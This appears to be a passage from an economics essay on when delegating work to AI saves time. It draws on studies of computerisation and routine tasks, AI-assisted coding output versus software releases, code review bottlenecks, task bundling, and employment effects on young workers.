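Delegating a one-hour task that takes 5 minutes to explain and 10 minutes to check saves time on average if the machine succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes, the machine has to succeed more than 75% of the time. If explaining and checking take an hour, delegation saves no time even if the machine never fails. At a success rate of 60%, the average in the MIT trial, delegation saves time only if explaining and checking take less than 60% of the time needed to do the task oneself.

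People might delegate routine tasks before open-ended ones, even if machines were equally good at both, because routine work is easier to check. A routine task has a known result, so someone can check a total, for example, by comparing it with a bank statement. To check a market analysis, a manager may have to read the same sources and repeat much of the reasoning.

Missed errors raise the required success rate further. Suppose the check catches 80% of failures, and each missed one takes ten hours to fix. In the first example, a failure then adds an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600 = 168 minutes instead of 60, and the success rate has to exceed 73% instead of 25%. Without any check, it would have to exceed 91%. The time lost to mistakes can therefore matter more than the machine's average performance.

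Checking also limits total automation. If checking takes a fifth of the time the work used to take, people still spend a fifth of the original hours on it even after delegating every task. Working their original hours, the same people could oversee at most five times as much output. The managers in the German experiment rated human review at 4.32 out of 5 even for standardised work, so this limit may apply to routine tasks too, unless firms trust machines to do the checking.

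Explaining a task can take as much effort as checking it. In the Delegation Divide ratings, the most common barrier in office work was access, which affected 64% of professionals' work and 74% of managers'. An employee who has spent years with a client knows things that nobody has written down, and somebody has to tell an agent those things. Once a company has connected an agent to its files and calendars, each new request takes less explaining, even if the model hasn't improved.

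A law that requires a licensed person's signature applies whatever the agent's success rate. That person still has to spend enough time on the work to take responsibility for it, so c has a minimum. Some people also keep tasks because they enjoy them, such as planning a holiday, but the formula counts that time only as a loss.

The size of the lag is hard to measure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that countries with more delegable work also use Claude more, with a correlation of 0.86 across 101 countries, and that middle-income countries don't fall further behind than rich ones. This shows that use follows the kind of work people do, but it doesn't show how much of the delegable work they delegate. The correlation could be just as high if every country delegated only a tenth of what agents could do. Across occupations, where habits and rules differ more, the correlation was 0.69.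 Claude models also produced the delegability ratings, so some of the correlation may come from how the models rate their own abilities.

### Why people delegate work that machines do badly

Companies use Claude in its most automated form through the API, yet Claude judged only 49% of those attempts successful. Automating a task can still make sense at that rate. A company that sorts thousands of emails writes the instructions once, so s is close to zero for each email. If checking the result with a program also takes almost no effort, any success rate above zero saves some work. Some of the failures may also be incomplete steps in longer exchanges that eventually succeeded.

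Delegation is riskier when nobody can check the result. By Anthropic's estimate, about 18% of software requests come from people who couldn't write the software themselves. These people often can't tell whether the code is secure either. They can see that the program runs and may take that as success. In the formula, c looks small because they don't check security, and p looks high because they never discover the failures.

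Trust can therefore grow without good evidence. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it. That is reasonable if they had seen it work, but it is dangerous to delegate more merely because they had seen nothing go wrong. People usually discover mistakes in a routine task with a known result, and can adjust how much they delegate. After a bad hire or a poor choice of strategy, however, they may never learn what the better choice would have been.

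## Evidence from output, employment and past computerisation

The tasks people delegate to machines should eventually change how much people produce and which jobs employers fill. There are only a few years of such evidence for AI, but there are decades of it for computers, which took over much office and factory work from the 1970s onwards.

### Routine work in the computer age

The main evidence that computers took over routine work before other work comes from the 2003 study by Autor, Levy and Murnane, which also supplied the usual definition of routine work. They measured what people did at work using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a handbook in which US government examiners had rated thousands of jobs. They chose one rating to represent each of five types of task and matched the ratings to workers in census and survey data from 1960 to 1998.

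| Type of task | Rating that stands for it | Trend after 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics needed | Up |
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning | Up |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | Down |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Down |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Down |

Both kinds of routine work grew slightly in the 1960s, then declined faster in each later decade as computers became cheaper. Nonroutine manual work had been declining since 1960, so computers probably weren't the main cause of that decline. Industries that adopted computers fastest also moved fastest from routine to analytic and interactive tasks. Autor and colleagues estimated that these shifts explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that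 came from changes in tasks within occupations, which wouldn't show up in a count of secretaries or machinists.

The ratings are rough measures of how routine a job is. Surgeons need finger dexterity, though their work is not routine, and a job that needs mathematics may consist largely of routine calculation. The study also measured how much labour went into each type of task, so it shows which work people stopped doing but not how fast machines improved at it.

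Clerks and machine operators tend to earn mid-range wages. If computers replaced them, employment should have shifted towards the best-paid and worst-paid jobs, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, found this pattern across 16 western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of total employment in middle-paid occupations fell by about nine percentage points, while the share in high-paid ones rose by almost six and in low-paid ones by almost four.

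Computers may not have caused this polarisation. Bárány and Siegel (2018), in *Job Polarization and Structural Change*, traced polarisation in the United States back to the 1950s and linked it to the decline of manufacturing relative to services. Imports and offshoring also removed many factory jobs that count as routine. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality?*, doubted that American employment had polarised at all. When they grouped workers by their own wages instead of their occupation's average, the middle had shrunk, but the lowest-paid group had shrunk slightly too. These objections weaken the link between computers and polarisation more than the link between computers and routine tasks, since Autor and colleagues also found the task shifts within industries and occupations.

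Automating routine tasks reduced employment in the occupations that relied on them but often raised wages there. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* explains this by the expertise that the remaining tasks require. When automation removes the tasks that need the least expertise, fewer people qualify for the rest of the job, so employment falls and wages rise. Removing the expert tasks lets more people do the job, which raises employment and lowers wages.

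### Why language models weaken the old order

With language models, programmers no longer have to write down the rules of a task, so machines can attempt nonroutine work such as medical diagnosis and legal writing.

Programming is another example. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that in the United States, AI writes 29% of functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in the programming language Python. That doesn't mean AI does 29% of programmers' work, because programmers also have to decide what to build and make the pieces fit together.

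Language models have barely affected the physical side of cleaning and nursing, which are also nonroutine work, so they haven't simply reversed the old order in which routine tasks were automated first. Whether these models can automate a task probably depends more on the supply of examples and the ease of checking results than on whether anyone can write down the rules.

### Faster coding and slower releases

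Software development is the clearest current test of what happens when machines speed up some tasks much more than others. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the project. The team periodically publishes a release for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately. They compared how output changed within each pair. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when initial experimentation was over.

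| | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The study's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are sums of results from different groups of people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. The release figure also leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Excluding these agents from the commit figure too lowers it to 145%, which is still much larger than 30%.

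The 180% is also an average of individual percentage changes. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. For the most active quarter, who make most of the commits, the three effects add up to only 90%.

People may also adopt a tool just as they get busier. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from busier periods, it would explain only a small part of the effect of agents.

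They explain the shrinking gains by weak links, since people have to put in effort at each stage that AI doesn't speed up. To estimate how strong this effect is, they fitted a model to the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

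[0.75 · A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With 3.28 times as many lines of code, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files, 1.30, 1.19 and 1.13 times as much output at the next three stages, and 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10. Even with unlimited code, the formula gives only 1.09 times as many releases. Agents that work with the developer raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with the later stages.

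The elasticity is less certain than the effects. The steepest drop, from 228% more lines of code to 51% more files, may not involve a human bottleneck, because a developer can write three times as much code in the same file.

### Review, demand and measurement

Code review is the most obvious place for a bottleneck. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using data from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

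That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI give 1.14 and 1.18. Neither result is significant at the 5% level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The 1.46 may also be too high for the industry as a whole, because this company had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer collections of code but by 12% in those from before 2022, and the 12% could be due to chance.

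The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a numerical target. The extra work wasn't mainly routine either. At April 2026 levels of use, developers produced 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Maintenance, such as updating documentation, grew only at the overall rate. This is some evidence against the routine-first order, but He and colleagues sorted the pull requests largely by title, and some of the fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code.

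Reviewers couldn't keep up, because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. Most of the code still got through because AI took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reversals of merged changes didn't rise as a share of the total, but that measure misses security flaws and code that is hard to maintain.

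AI-written pull requests took about 22% longer from first commit to completion than similar ones by the same author. That fits a review bottleneck, but a longer wait delays releases without lowering their rate, unless the queue keeps growing. Review is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between commits and releases.

Measurement probably explains some of the smaller gain in releases. A team that publishes an update every month may put three times as many features into each one without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues were also able to study releases only for developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI, about a sixth of those who adopted Claude Code. But they find that gains shrink similarly among more and less active developers, so differences between the samples are unlikely to be the main reason.

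App store data offer some evidence on demand. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 came out in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also more than doubled, and new releases in Google's Android store recovered modestly from a long decline. But total use of each month's new releases over their first three months didn't rise in any of the three stores. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps or no way to find the good ones.

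Demirer and colleagues go further and rule out the possibility that users benefit from a better choice of apps, because a growing share of new apps finds almost no audience. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because the number of successful apps can grow even as their share falls. If new apps double from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still grows from 10,500 to 14,000.

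The gap between 180% and 30% therefore doesn't measure how much of AI's benefit gets lost. Larger releases would make the loss smaller than it looks, and unused apps would make it larger.

The two studies also differ on why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the study by He and colleagues, a developer's output kept rising with accumulated use and doubled after about nine months. But when they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so their data can't separate better models from more practice. If practice is the main cause, gains could continue for a while even if models stopped improving, but would level off as users became experienced.

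### Tasks that are hard to separate

Employers hire people for whole jobs, so a machine's speed at one task matters less if employers can't separate that task from the others. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on the cost of separating its tasks. In a weak bundle, a company can hand one task to AI without harming the rest of the job. In a strong bundle, doing so makes the rest of the work worse, so AI is more useful as an assistant.

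*Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) gives examples from the three economists' book *Messy Jobs*. A job is "messy" in this sense when its tasks depend on each other, which is different from a single task having unclear goals or changing conditions. A lorry driver has a "clean" job because somebody else loads the vehicle and plans the route. A bank manager who looks after small businesses has a messy job because, although AI can research a client's finances well, the manager needs that knowledge in the meeting.

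Suppose the manager spends 10 hours a week on research and 30 hours with clients. If AI does the research and the manager needs two hours to read it, the bank saves eight hours a week. But if the manager has to work through the accounts personally to give good advice, the bank saves no time, however good the AI's research is.

Garicano and colleagues conclude that difficulty does little to protect a job from automation, and that messy jobs will last longer than hard ones. Chess, a standard example of Moravec's paradox, fits the first claim because it is hard for people but computers play it well. Radiology is the usual example of the second. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals ten years earlier to stop training radiologists. There is now a shortage of radiologists, even with more than 500 approved AI products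 for medical imaging. Radiologists also check patients' histories, discuss treatment and sign reports.

But an ageing population also needs more scans, so we can't tell from the shortage how much the bundle protects radiologists. Lorry driving is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Autor and colleagues classed it as nonroutine and therefore hard to automate, while Garicano calls it one of the cleanest jobs. Most lorries still have drivers, and he thinks regulation is the main protection for clean jobs. METR's long doubling time for driving suggests that the task itself is also hard for machines. A job's structure determines whether a company can hand over a task once a machine can do it, but is little help in predicting when a machine will be able to.

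If bundles do hold, automation would be less gradual than progress on the individual tasks. A machine that could do only half the tasks in a strong bundle would replace nobody, but once it learned the rest it could replace the whole job at once. Companies can also loosen a bundle by reorganising work, which takes time. Garicano's earlier research on American police forces found that crime-mapping computers had almost no effect until departments changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results.

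Reorganisation can also lower pay. In Garicano and colleagues' model, splitting up jobs raises productivity most, but the people who used to do the automated task then compete for the remaining work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment comes from workers at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP. The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025.

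The 19% gap compares young people's employment in more exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones, so the actual fall in exposed occupations could be larger or smaller than 19%. If young people's employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, the gap would mean a fall of about 11% in exposed ones (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that the effect on total employment is small because there hasn't been the same decline among older workers or in less exposed occupations.

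Critics challenged the original result immediately, according to Fortune (2026), but SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites similar findings on hiring in the United States and Britain. The timing is a problem for the AI explanation because these effects begin in 2022, while ChatGPT came out only in November of that year and coding agents weren't widely available until 2025. Rising interest rates and cuts at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic are plausible causes of the early decline, but less convincing reasons for the gap to keep widening in 2026.

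Remote work is another possible cause. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, where beginners learn less from their colleagues, so a company with a remote team may prefer experienced staff. This would produce the same age pattern without any automation. The 2025 version of the payroll study found that jobs suited to remote work didn't account for the whole decline, though they may explain part of it.

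Wu (2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment. This finding and the payroll data can both be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but takes a job in a shop is employed, and one who returns to university doesn't count as unemployed. Unemployment figures would show a general collapse in graduate hiring, but not a shift away from particular occupations.

Much entry-level work isn't routine, so the age gap doesn't clearly support the routine-first order. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes junior lawyers who research precedents and junior consultants who do the analysis behind a recommendation. These tasks require judgement about what is relevant. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior engineers, a difference that could be chance. These figures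 measure how much AI helps engineers, not whether it replaces them, but they give no sign that junior programming is especially easy to automate.

Junior work may be easier to delegate because a senior colleague has often set the goal already and checks the result anyway, so replacing the junior with a machine adds little explaining or checking. The junior's tasks are also already separate from the senior's job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle can protect a top job while the less expert role beneath it disappears.

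This could eventually affect open-ended work too, because people learn to do it through entry-level tasks. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, managers may use cheaper AI to create new tasks, which gives beginners more to learn from, or companies may automate so much entry-level work that few people become skilled managers. Individual companies have too little reason to prevent the second outcome, since a trained worker can leave for a competitor. The model doesn't show which outcome is more likely, and the payroll data are too recent to show a shortage of experienced workers.

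### What aggregate figures can reveal

Employment depends on demand as well as on automation. The hours people work at a task equal total output divided by output per hour. If AI doubles output per hour and customers buy twice as much, hours don't change.

Even a correct figure for total labour saved wouldn't show how fast each type of task is being automated. Suppose routine work takes 60% of hours, open-ended work takes the other 40%, and machines save 6% of all hours in a year. That saving could come from automating 10% of routine work alone or 15% of open-ended work alone.

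Autor and Thompson reason that falling employment and rising pay in an occupation suggest that machines are removing its less expert tasks. But less expert tasks aren't always routine, and demand also affects wages. Separating routine from open-ended work requires repeated records of what people in the same occupation do, which payrolls don't contain.

Figures on AI use by firms have a similar weakness. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Individuals can start using a chatbot without any decision by their employer, and most firms are small businesses, many in trades where software can do little of the work. This may be why the rise seems slow for a technology that, as Chicago Booth Review reports,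 has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet.

The census question also records whether a firm uses AI, not how much. The company that He and colleagues studied would have counted as one user from July 2025 to April 2026, even though its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer over that period. The slow rise in the number of firms using AI is therefore good evidence that many businesses haven't started using it, but it is little help in judging how fast automation is advancing in those that have.
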